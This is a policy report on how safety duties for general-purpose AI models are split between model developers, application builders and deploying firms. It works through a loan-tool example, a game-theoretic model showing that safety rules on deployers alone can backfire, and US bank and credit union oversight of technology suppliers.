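# Who answers for the safety of a general-purpose AI model when the law regulates only the firms that deploy it

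## The parties to an AI product and the agencies that oversee them

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, from summarising a document to writing software. The company that trains the model usually sells access to it, and other firms build products on it. Banks use these products to assess loan applications, and hospitals use them to write up consultations. Regulators can inspect and penalise a bank or hospital, but the company that trained the model often has no such regulator, or has one in another country with different priorities. So when a product fails, the law may hold one firm responsible for a fault in the model that only the company that trained it can fix. Governments have been arguing about how to divide the safety duties since at least 2023 and have not reached agreement.

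The names for these parties vary between laws. In this report, the *model developer* is the company that trains the general-purpose model. An *application builder* adapts the model into a product for a particular use (EU law calls this company the provider of an AI system, and some academic writing calls it the deployer). The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The developer is upstream, and application builders and deployers are downstream. A *sector regulator* oversees one industry or one kind of product, such as banking or medical devices, and its *regulatory perimeter* is the range of firms and activities over which it has legal power.

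### One loan tool and the firms behind it

A bank might use an AI tool that reads loan applications, checks them against bank statements and recommends approval or refusal. Developing the underlying model is the first and most expensive step in making such a tool. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer estimated in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs around a hundred million dollars. Few companies can pay that, so a handful of developers supply everyone else. The developer chooses the training data and is the only party that knows in any detail what it contains. It also trains the model to refuse some requests and answer others, and tests it before release. It does not know which bank will use the model, on which applicants, under which country's lending law, or whether a person will read the recommendation before the bank sends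 its decision.

The application builder typically reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. The builder writes the standing instructions that go with every loan file, covering what the model should look for, what it should ignore, and when it should pass the case to a person. The builder can also give the model documents to consult, such as the bank's lending policy, and add filters that catch bad answers. Some developers let the builder fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the builder's own examples. The builder can test the whole product on old loan files, but it can't inspect the original training data and has little control over what the model refuses to do.

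The bank knows the applicants, the local law and, after a year or two, which borrowers repaid. It can run paired tests, feeding the tool two files that differ only in the applicant's name. It decides whether a loan officer reviews each recommendation and how much time the officer has for the review, and it can switch the tool off. It sees almost nothing of the model itself. Human review seems to be the bank's best safeguard, though Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that reviewers may in time stop judging for themselves and approve whatever the system suggests.

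Now suppose the paired tests show that the tool marks down applicants with certain surnames because the model picked up the association from its training data. The bank can overrule the tool or drop it. The builder can strip out the names, which may help for a while, but addresses, schools and phrasing carry much of the same information, and removing the association from the model takes retraining. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) gives the general rule that when customers have only an API, the developer alone controls the model's data and design, so any change to either has to come from the developer. The same applies when a clinical-notes tool wrongly refuses to record a patient's account of an overdose, or when an update changes the behaviour of every product built on the model overnight. The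 developer can't fix many other failures, such as a bank using a tool meant for small personal loans to judge mortgages, or giving its officers ten seconds to review each file.

Control over a model depends heavily on how it reached the customer, and Brown sets out seven kinds of supply chain identified by a team at the Centre for European Policy Studies. A bank that receives the model itself, rather than a connection to it, can retrain it on its own data, and the developer then knows less about what the result will do. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, are the extreme case. The developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded, though a skilled downstream firm can fix its own. Fine-tuning also blurs the line between developer and deployer. Hacker and colleagues think the law should treat a firm as a developer if it changes the risks by removing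 a model's safety layers or fine-tuning on biased data, but not if it does routine fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act has its own categories for this.

All this matters more because firms that supply an AI product often don't pass on knowledge of its risks to the firms that use it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. A firm may also not know that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when a model, a builder's instructions and a bank's data, each reasonable alone, are first used together. The bank could require disclosure in its contract, but it would have to know what to ask for, and Brown points out that upstream suppliers are often the larger party, so a small customer may have little room to negotiate. Brown also cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms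 but saw addressing them as the job of someone else, nearly always elsewhere in the system of production.

Reed and colleagues conclude that rules aimed only at the firm using AI make that firm liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They would keep the firm chiefly responsible but also regulate its suppliers. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though regulating suppliers would not obviously benefit it. The argument is a legal one based on how the rules and the supply chain fit together, and neither Reed and colleagues nor Brown counts how often a developer has refused a bank's request for information.

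### Why governments began with uses

Many governments nonetheless began by regulating the firms that deploy AI. In a white paper of March 2023, under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology", the UK government argued that risk depends on how people use AI. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop may share its technology with one used in medical diagnosis, but the government didn't think the same rules should apply to both. It also declined to label whole sectors high-risk, because some uses of AI in critical infrastructure, such as spotting scratches on machinery, pose little risk. It thought existing regulators understood these differences and could weigh the risks of using AI against the benefits lost by not using it. It expected a new regulator for all AI to cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing expert regulators.

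The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and leave sector-specific applications to existing agencies with expertise in the subject. It goes further than the British paper by recommending that US states be barred from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models, although states could still enforce their general laws, such as those against fraud. It also recommends that national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, a more limited role than a regulator's.

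Safety engineers have their own reasons for starting with how a system is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard is being able to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Car-industry standards do allow engineers to assess a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three researchers had advised on such a part, an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. A motor has far fewer possible uses than a general-purpose model, but they report that covering every possible arrangement was still harder than analysing an actual design.

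Another, simpler reason is that most countries are what Hacker and colleagues call "deployer states", with few or no big developers of their own. A small country can write a rule for a foreign developer, but it usually can't get hold of the people responsible or the company's assets, as it can with a local bank.

The bank's loan tool and the hospital's clinical-notes tool may run on the same model. If that model sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarizes a long document, the loan tool will misstate a credit history and the clinical-notes tool will misstate an allergy. The banking regulator sees a lending problem, the health regulator sees a record-keeping problem, and neither has much reason to look for a common cause. Engineers call this a common mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. McDermid and colleagues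 note that two models with the same training data will probably have similar limitations, so buying a second model as a check may not help much. Reed and colleagues describe a version specific to finance, in which AI agents at many firms, built on similar models, all settle on the same trading strategy without anyone colluding and move the market together. McDermid and colleagues also observe that a sector regulator has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks beyond its own domain.

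The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, still favoured regulating uses for the large majority of AI systems. But it accepted that a single flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm across the whole economy, that many regulators can struggle to enforce their rules against the companies that train the most powerful models, and that the firms using those models may be badly placed to find or fix the risks. It gave the example of an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British company. The tool is built on a foreign developer's model, which was trained on biased employment records, and a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, it is difficult to hold anyone liable except the accountancy firm, which had no part in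 making the model. Placing liability on that firm alone may also give the developer less reason to take care.

The argument from context shows that somebody has to judge the loan tool as a loan tool, but the model itself may still need examining. McDermid and colleagues favour both kinds of oversight: sector regulators for particular products, and national AI regulators that watch for risks crossing sectors and share what they learn. The remaining dispute is over how much the national regulators would add. Rules for developers will largely duplicate the work of banks and hospitals if those firms can catch most faults by testing the finished product. But if the faults are rare, well hidden or identical everywhere, downstream testing will find them late, and every firm will have to pay to find them again.

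Britain has since moved slightly closer to regulating the developers of AI models. In September, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body and regulation of the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. These are still proposals. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,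 found that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory role and can test new models only with their developers' agreement.

### Gaps in authority, information and action

Oversight of a product like the loan tool can fail in several ways that call for different remedies. A *gap in authority* exists when no regulator has legal power over the party that could prevent the harm. Reed and colleagues describe a case from early 2026 in which online safety law allowed Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to investigate whether the social network X had dealt properly with the risk of its users encountering illegal AI-generated images. The law gave Ofcom no power to investigate how the standalone version of Grok, an AI chatbot, created such images.

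A *gap in information* exists when the party with the duty, or its regulator, cannot obtain the facts it needs about the model. For example, a bank might have to show that its lending is fair without being able to find out what the training data contained.

A *gap in action* occurs when a regulator has the power to act but does not use it, often because it believes another regulator is responsible. Brown discusses a hiring tool, built on a general-purpose model, that could concern both Britain's equality regulator and its data-protection regulator. If each left the tool to the other, nobody would examine it, and giving either regulator more power would not change that.

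Agencies that share a field have some standard ways to coordinate. A *memorandum of understanding* is a written agreement between agencies about their respective roles and what they will share. Courts usually cannot enforce it. In *joint rulemaking*, two or more agencies write one rule together or separate rules that match. A *lead agency* has the main responsibility for a matter that involves several agencies. Any of these may help close a gap in information or action. A gap in authority is harder to close, because agencies that lack power over a model developer cannot gain it by agreeing with each other.

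Some of the cases that follow come from outside AI: energy trading, airline cabins, car emissions, derivatives and biotechnology. They are evidence about how agencies divide work, but each comparison with AI needs its own argument. The questions in every case are who has the duty to prevent the harm, who has the information, and who has the power to act. If the model beneath the loan tool has a fault, the bank has the duty, the developer has most of the information and is the only one able to repair the model, and the banking regulator may be able to give orders only to the bank.

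## How a safety rule for deployers alone can make products less safe

A safety rule that binds only the bank may also lead the developer to spend less on safety, because the developer knows the bank must bring its loan tool up to the required standard and will have to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) works out when this would make the finished product less safe than it would have been with no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026.

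The argument is mathematical and uses no data from real firms. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for Fast Company Middle East, that the work does not measure any existing law or establish whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. It examines only how one firm responds when a rule limits another firm's choices.

### The game

The game has two firms, a developer that Laufer and colleagues call the "generalist" and a downstream firm they call the "domain specialist". The downstream firm stands for everyone after the developer, so in the loan example the application builder and the bank count as one firm. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and only the two firms can raise it.

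A regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for each firm. Either floor can be zero. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, which must meet the developer's floor. The downstream firm sees that level and sets the final level β₁, either by raising β₀ or by leaving it unchanged if it already meets the downstream floor. The firms then sell the product and split the revenue as agreed. Either firm can withdraw at its turn, in which case neither earns anything.

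Revenue is r times β₁, which means that buyers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share δ of it and the downstream firm receives the rest. Costs are quadratic, so twice as much safety work costs four times as much, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive the work is for each firm. What each firm earns after costs (its "utility" in the paper) is:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

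An important assumption is that the downstream firm pays only for the safety it adds, so its first improvements are cheap however safe the model already was.

### A worked example

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the downstream firm's. Each unit of safety brings that firm half a unit of revenue, and the marginal cost of safety is twice the amount it has already added. The two are equal at 0.25, so the firm adds that much whatever the developer did earlier. The developer can predict this, so it knows that any safety it builds in will carry through to the finished product. It faces the same marginal revenue and cost, so it also adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

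A floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm alone can make the product less safe, even though the product already clears that floor. If the developer does nothing, the downstream firm must do all the work itself, at a cost of 0.49², or 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, which leaves it 0.0049, still better than dropping out. The developer also collects 0.245 and has no costs, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it had before. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49 because the developer has withdrawn 0.25 and the downstream firm has added only 0.24.

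Some other floors reduce safety by more than 0.01. Call the floor θ. A developer that does no safety work earns θ/2. When θ is above 0.375, this is more than the 0.1875 it would otherwise earn. The downstream firm, doing all the safety work, earns θ/2 − θ², which is positive only while θ is below 0.5. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe, because the developer stops contributing and the downstream firm brings the product only up to the floor. The loss is largest just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save in costs, so it carries on as before.

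Rules on both firms can do much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream firm, each firm adds 0.5, receives 0.5 in revenue, spends 0.25 and earns 0.25. The product is twice as safe as it was without rules, and both firms earn more. A simple promise would not have achieved this, because if the developer went to 0.5 voluntarily, the downstream firm would still add only 0.25 and the developer would earn only 0.125. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by letting the other make the effort. Rules on both firms act as what economists call a commitment device, because each firm can count on the other to do its part.

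The same formulas give the outcome for other combinations of floors:

| Floors | Model's safety | Product's safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on downstream firm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on downstream firm | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
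| 0.5 on developer, 1 on downstream firm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor of 1 on the downstream firm alone produces a product just as safe as the pair of floors does, but the firms split the cost differently. With the single floor, the developer does just enough to keep the downstream firm from leaving the deal, and the downstream firm earns nothing.

A token duty on the developer does not solve the problem either. If the downstream floor stays at 0.49 and the developer faces a floor of 0.1, the developer does exactly 0.1, earns 0.235, and the product still ends at 0.49. To keep the rule from making the product less safe, the developer's floor would have to be about 0.24, nearly as much as the developer would have done with no rule. Laws that place duties on both parties, as the EU's AI Act does, could therefore still have this effect if the developer's duties were light enough.

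The fixed equal split is a simplification. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues let the two firms bargain after they learn of the rule and choose the split that maximises their combined earnings. Without a rule, they still take half each. With the 0.49 floor, the developer takes 351/400 of the revenue (about 88%), brings the model's safety to 0.245 and earns about 0.37, while the downstream firm earns nothing. The firms now share the safety work, but safety still falls to 0.49. Few real firms would accept such a bargain, but a floor also backfired in simulations using two other standard bargaining rules, which give more weight to the worse-off party.

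The size of the developer's share matters more. If the developer received a fifth of the revenue instead of half, it would have less to gain by withdrawing, so only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire. A developer's fee is probably a small part of what a bank earns from lending, so the range of floors that backfire may also be narrow for the loan tool.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind where costs are quadratic and both firms receive some of the revenue, there is a floor on the downstream firm alone that makes the product less safe. They also prove that there is always a pair of floors, slightly above what the two firms would have done anyway, that makes the product safer and leaves both firms better off.

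In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended both theorems to firms that choose performance as well as safety. The first theorem still holds as long as work on one does not make the other so expensive that a firm would neglect one altogether. The second needs an extra condition, because the market may already reward firms for improving both safety and performance if the two strongly reinforce each other. In that case, rules on both firms might raise safety without raising earnings.

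These theorems establish that harmful floors exist, but they do not establish how wide the harmful range is or how likely a regulator is to choose a floor within it. A floor at or above the safety level the product would have reached anyway cannot make the product less safe, because any product on sale must meet the floor. A very strong floor can still keep the product off the market. In the worked example, this happens when the floor is above 2, because no level of effort by the developer then leaves both firms with a profit.

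A regulator who knew how safe products already were could avoid this problem by setting the floor above that level. That is harder when one floor covers several industries. Laufer and colleagues simulated one developer with three downstream firms, which in the revised paper might serve health care, law and finance, and gave all three the same floor. In the first version of the paper, a floor of 1.2 made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety. In the revised example, all three became less safe. Regulating the developer alone made all three slightly safer, and setting floors for the developer and the downstream firms kept that gain and also improved the least safe product. The difference between the two versions suggests that the number of industries harmed depends on the costs and revenues chosen, though the floor on downstream firms alone lowered total safety in both.

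In larger simulations with one downstream firm, safety floors backfired where the theory predicts, when the downstream floor was just under the level reached without rules and the developer's floor was low or absent. One simulation covered 105,651 pairs of floors with an equal split, and another covered 49,686 games with different splits.

Sector regulators usually set a floor for only some of a developer's customers. Laufer and colleagues leave separate rules for each industry to later work, but their formulas can be used to estimate what would happen. With three identical downstream firms, the numbers from the worked example and no rules, the developer now earns from three products, so it raises the model's safety to 0.75 and each product ends at 1. If one firm, a bank, then has to meet a floor of 1.2, extra safety in the model no longer raises the developer's income from the bank, because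 the bank's product will end at 1.2 regardless. The developer cuts back to 0.5, and the bank makes up the difference. The other two firms still add 0.25 each, so their products fall from 1 to 0.75. If one of them is a hospital, the banking rule has protected borrowers but made the hospital's product less safe, and the banking regulator would have no reason to notice.

### Whether real firms would behave this way

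Measuring safety with a single number assumes that the two firms' work is interchangeable, so the downstream firm can always make up for a careless developer by working harder. In the surname example it could not, because only retraining removes the association. Laufer's article makes a similar point about software for clinical notes, whose maker cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. The outcome depends on whether the regulator's test detects the fault. If it does, the bank cannot pass, nobody sells the product, and the developer loses its income too, which gives it a good reason to keep investing. If the test misses the fault, the bank formally complies and applicants are worse off than the arithmetic suggests.

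The downstream firm in the game also cannot make the model worse. In practice, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, and a rule on the downstream firm may be the most direct way to prevent that.

The result also depends on buyers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would invest without a rule, so safety would start at zero and no floor could lower it. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give reasons to doubt that buyers can reward quality reliably. Customers find it hard to predict how often an AI product will make things up, and some sellers exaggerate. They cite DoNotPay, which falsely claimed that its "robot lawyer" could replace human legal expertise. With the loan tool, the bank will pay for accurate predictions of who repays, but the applicants who would gain from fair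 treatment are not the buyers. A rule on the bank alone therefore looks more useful against unfair treatment than against errors that cost the bank money.

Enforcement in the game is perfect. If the developer did nothing and the bank ignored its floor of 0.49, the bank would add only its usual 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125, less than it earned without a rule. The developer's plan therefore works only if the bank's regulator is effective, so the danger is greatest in industries with strict supervision, where a developer can be most confident that its customers will comply.

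The most serious omission is probably rival developers. When the developer in the worked example withdraws, the downstream firm's earnings fall from 0.1875 to 0.0049. A rival that still brought its model to 0.25 could offer the same split, restore the downstream firm's earnings to 0.1875, and earn the same amount itself. The downstream firm would have good reason to switch if switching were cheap and it could tell which model was safer. Neither is certain when there are only a handful of developers and they disclose little. Laufer and colleagues list competition among developers, and among downstream firms, as open questions.

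A good contract might also replace the developer's floor. The firms in the game agree only on how to share revenue, and Laufer and colleagues say their second theorem could be read as showing that such contracts are poor ones. A bank could instead refuse to pay unless the model reached an agreed level of safety. It would need a way to check the model's safety and enough bargaining power to insist on the condition. Brown's account of small customers and large suppliers gives reason to doubt that it would have that power. The developer in the game also pays nothing when the product hurts someone, whereas lawsuits might give a real developer another reason to take care.

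### A reply, and what would settle it

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a different game and found that a minimum safety requirement for deployers alone did not backfire. In this game, one developer sells model access to several competing firms and bargains with each over the fee. Accidents cost these firms money through lost reputation or penalties, and either the developer or the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training data. A requirement below the safety level the firms would choose themselves changes nothing. A higher requirement never makes the developer invest less in safety and may make it invest more, although a very strict one could lead firms not to use the model at all.

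Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' earlier game and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The point about bargaining is not very convincing, since Laufer and colleagues did simulate bargaining over the revenue share and still found backfiring. The costs look more important. In Tsoy's game, each extra piece of training data costs the same and helps less than the one before, so an unregulated downstream firm aims for a fixed total and buys whatever the developer left out. The developer can already rely on this, so a weak floor gives it no new guarantee. In the earlier game, an unregulated downstream firm adds 0.25 regardless of what it receives, so a floor gives the developer a guarantee it did not have before.

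Tsoy's result also assumes perfect enforcement and identical downstream firms, and it covers everyday errors such as unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks. Tsoy finds that a developer may invest too little in safety even from the industry's own point of view, because the fees it negotiates do not fully compensate it for the benefits its safety work brings to customers.

The disagreement is largely about what unregulated downstream firms do when the model they buy gets less safe, and evidence could settle that. Developers often update their models. When an update scores worse on a fixed safety test, researchers could check whether the products built on it also become less safe, as Laufer and colleagues would predict, or stay about as safe because their builders do more safety work, as Tsoy would predict.

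To test for the backfiring effect, researchers would need the developer's safety spending, test results for the model without the builder's additions, and failure rates for the finished products, all from before and after a rule that applied only to downstream firms. They would also need a comparison group, such as developers with few customers in the regulated industry, because models change for many other reasons. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which documents the links between firms instead of assuming them, could help identify such a group. Nobody appears to have published a test like this. The spending figures would have to come from developers and the failure rates from banks and hospitals, and a sector regulator can usually demand only the failure rates.

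## US banks and credit unions: two ways of overseeing a supplier

American banks and credit unions make similar loans and buy similar software, but their regulators have different powers over the companies that supply it. Three federal agencies supervise banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They can hold a bank responsible for its supplier's work and can also examine that work at the supplier. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members. It can hold a credit union responsible for a supplier's work, but since the end of 2001 it has had no power to examine the supplier.

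Comparing US banks with credit unions is close to a natural experiment on whether a sector regulator does better when it can oversee suppliers directly. The results are unclear, partly because nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the two groups, and partly because there is no sign that the banking agencies have used their power over suppliers on a model developer.

### Oversight by contract

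The three banking agencies' main advice on suppliers is their joint *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), published in the Federal Register. CUInsight's *Third-party risks and credit unions* quotes its central principle, that using a third party "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. A bank that buys the loan tool therefore answers for an unlawful refusal as if its own staff had written the software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Regulators Issue Final Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2023) explains that the guidance sets broad principles, which each bank adapts to its own case. The guidance covers five stages of a supplier relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination.

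During planning, the bank works out what could go wrong if it outsources a task. It can do this reasonably well for the loan tool because the main dangers (unfair refusals, bad loans and leaked data) are familiar.

Due diligence is harder because the bank's supplier is the application builder, and the model developer supplies the builder. Before signing, the bank should look into its supplier's finances, experience, security and dependence on subcontractors. But if the bank asks whether the training data led the model to rate people with certain surnames lower, the builder can only pass on what the developer has disclosed. When a supplier withholds information, the agencies advise the bank to record what it could not learn, and then to add controls of its own, look for other evidence or choose another supplier. Paired tests on the finished tool are probably the best other evidence, though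 they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

At the contract stage, the bank can ask for a right to audit, notice of important changes and limits on subcontracting. A builder can't promise an audit of the developer if the developer never agreed to one. The agencies recognise that some banks have little bargaining power and suggest that they negotiate as a group. Banks already have this problem with core providers, the companies that run the systems recording their accounts and transactions. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' view that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Core providers depend on banks for their income, whereas a model developer has customers in every industry and one community bank's business matters very little to it.

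Monitoring works best when the product stays the same long enough for last quarter's results to still apply, but they may not after the developer updates the model. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which helps, but they eventually retire it, and the bank then has to test again on the developer's timetable. A bank that ends its contract with one builder may also find that the next one uses the same model.

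Large banks fall short too, so weak bargaining power can't be the whole problem. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an OCC review of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many of the banks managed the risks satisfactorily, but some had classed their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. The seven also gave the OCC only limited information about their efforts to evaluate bias. A bank can test for bias without seeing any training data, by running paired tests.

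### The proposed replacement

On September 11, 2026, the agencies, now joined by the NCUA, proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a less detailed text. They later extended the comment period to December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 text remains in place until they finalize the new one.

Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the proposed changes. The agencies would accept that a supplier might refuse site visits or be unable to share everything a bank requests, and would let the bank decide that other factors make up for this. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The bank would still be liable for what its suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking work.

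For general-purpose models, the agencies are partly being realistic in relaxing their expectation that a bank get the facts it needs, since no community bank was going to obtain a developer's training data under the old text either. But the bank would still keep the whole duty, and fewer banks will probably press developers for answers.

The proposal also defines a supplier as "higher-risk" if disruption of the relationship would cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. That definition suits a payment system that might go down, but it fits the surname fault badly because the loan tool would be running normally while it treated applicants unfairly. The agencies would also no longer expect a bank to keep a list of all its suppliers. A regulator can use such lists to discover that fifty banks depend on the same company, although a list of direct suppliers may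 name only the builders and miss the developer whose model they use.

Banks could rely on a consortium or a standard-setting body for some of the vetting, so that hundreds of them would not have to question the same supplier separately. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft plan dated July 21, outlines a voluntary public-private body that would set standards for bank suppliers and run a certification programme. Such a body would have more leverage than a single bank, but because it would be voluntary, a developer with plenty of other customers could still decline to take part.

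### Guidance on models leaves out generative AI

Banks also have guidance on the models themselves, which has changed a good deal since GAO reported. From 2011 the standard text was known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It told banks to test their models independently, including the ones they bought, and to ask vendors for evidence of how they had built and tested their products. If a vendor would not reveal a model's inner workings, the bank was to rely more on testing how the outputs responded to different inputs. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance.

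The three banking agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. According to the OCC's summary, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the replacement still covers models bought from vendors and the need to validate them, but it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the replacement to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

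A large bank therefore has specific guidance for a conventional credit-scoring formula but none for the language model that reads the application. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the expectations that apply to everything they do. Those expectations are much less specific about testing. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so more detailed guidance may follow.

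Oversight of banks and credit unions became more alike in April 2026, when the banking agencies removed generative AI from their model guidance. In 2025 GAO had criticised the NCUA because its model guidance, last updated in 2016, covered only models of interest-rate risk, while the banking agencies' principles applied to every type of model, including AI. GAO recommended that the NCUA broaden its guidance. By March 2026 the NCUA had published a web page of AI resources, which GAO did not consider a substitute for detailed guidance. For a tool built on a general-purpose model, the largest remaining difference between bank and credit union oversight is the power to examine suppliers.

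### Examining the supplier directly

That power comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to perform certain services, the banking agencies may regulate and examine that work to the same extent as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Congress wrote the Act with paper banking in mind, and it covers sorting cheques, calculating interest and mailing statements, along with "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". The bank must notify its regulator of a service contract within 30 days. According to GAO, the agencies may also seek corrective measures when the supplier itself breaks the law or acts unsafely.

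Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that the agencies already examine significant service providers. In November 2025 the OCC asked whether to share parts of its examination reports with more banks, which could help a bank still choosing a supplier. In September 2026 the agencies issued a joint statement, listed in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), on supervising some of the services that core providers sell to community banks. So the agencies do use their power to examine suppliers, at least those whose main business is banking.

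The Act probably covers the builder's service, since reading a loan file and checking it against bank statements is plausibly a clerical or statistical function. It is less clear whether the Act also covers the model developer, which supplies the builder. The Act applies when a bank causes a service to be performed for it "by contract or otherwise", and an agency could argue that "otherwise" includes a subcontractor whose servers process every application. The developer might reply that it sells a general tool to the builder and performs no service for any bank.

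It may be harder to determine what an examiner could look at. The Act covers the performance of the service, and the developer trained the model before the bank became a customer. An agency could argue that it cannot judge the service without examining how the developer trained and tested the model, but a developer would have reason to contest this. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no outside service to examine. The UK and the EU have avoided some of these questions by giving financial regulators direct oversight of designated critical suppliers.

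Cloud computing is the nearest precedent for examining an AI developer. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. Like a model developer, Amazon's cloud business serves every industry and could do without any one bank. But bank examiners have inspected security controls and backup systems for decades, and they have much less experience judging how a company trains an AI model.

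There is no public record of a US banking agency examining a model developer under the Act, but the agencies keep examination reports confidential, so one may have done so. Officials' statements suggest that they are still deciding what to do. In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that regulators were considering how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos model (Roland 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*). Roland also mentions third-party guidance, which would apply to banks.

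The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* describes examiners asking banks about vendors, subcontractors, "kill switches" and plans for system failures. A bank can answer most of these questions from its own files, but it can't explain why a model learned to give people with a particular surname lower scores. The agencies may have the power to ask the model's supplier, which could at least investigate.

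### Credit unions without the second power

The NCUA once had a similar power. Congress granted it in 1998, when regulators feared that computers would misread dates in the year 2000, and let it expire on December 31, 2001. In November 2001, the agency sent every federally insured credit union a letter, *Due Diligence Over Third Party Service Providers* (2001), about vetting outside partners, especially in lending. Since the power expired, the NCUA has had to depend on credit unions to do that vetting.

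Credit unions are not well placed to oversee their AI suppliers. GAO's interviewees said that credit unions typically lack the resources to develop AI systems themselves, and NCUA officials said that they already use third-party models for loan decisions, stress testing and customer support. One AI supplier told GAO that credit unions using its model had reported a 40 percent increase in credit approvals for women and people of color. The NCUA can look for this effect in each credit union's loan files, but it has no right to examine the supplier's model.

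GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving the NCUA the power to examine technology suppliers, and repeated the recommendation in 2025. In May 2022, a House committee approved a bill that would grant this power, according to Regulatory Report, but Congress had not passed one as of February 2025.

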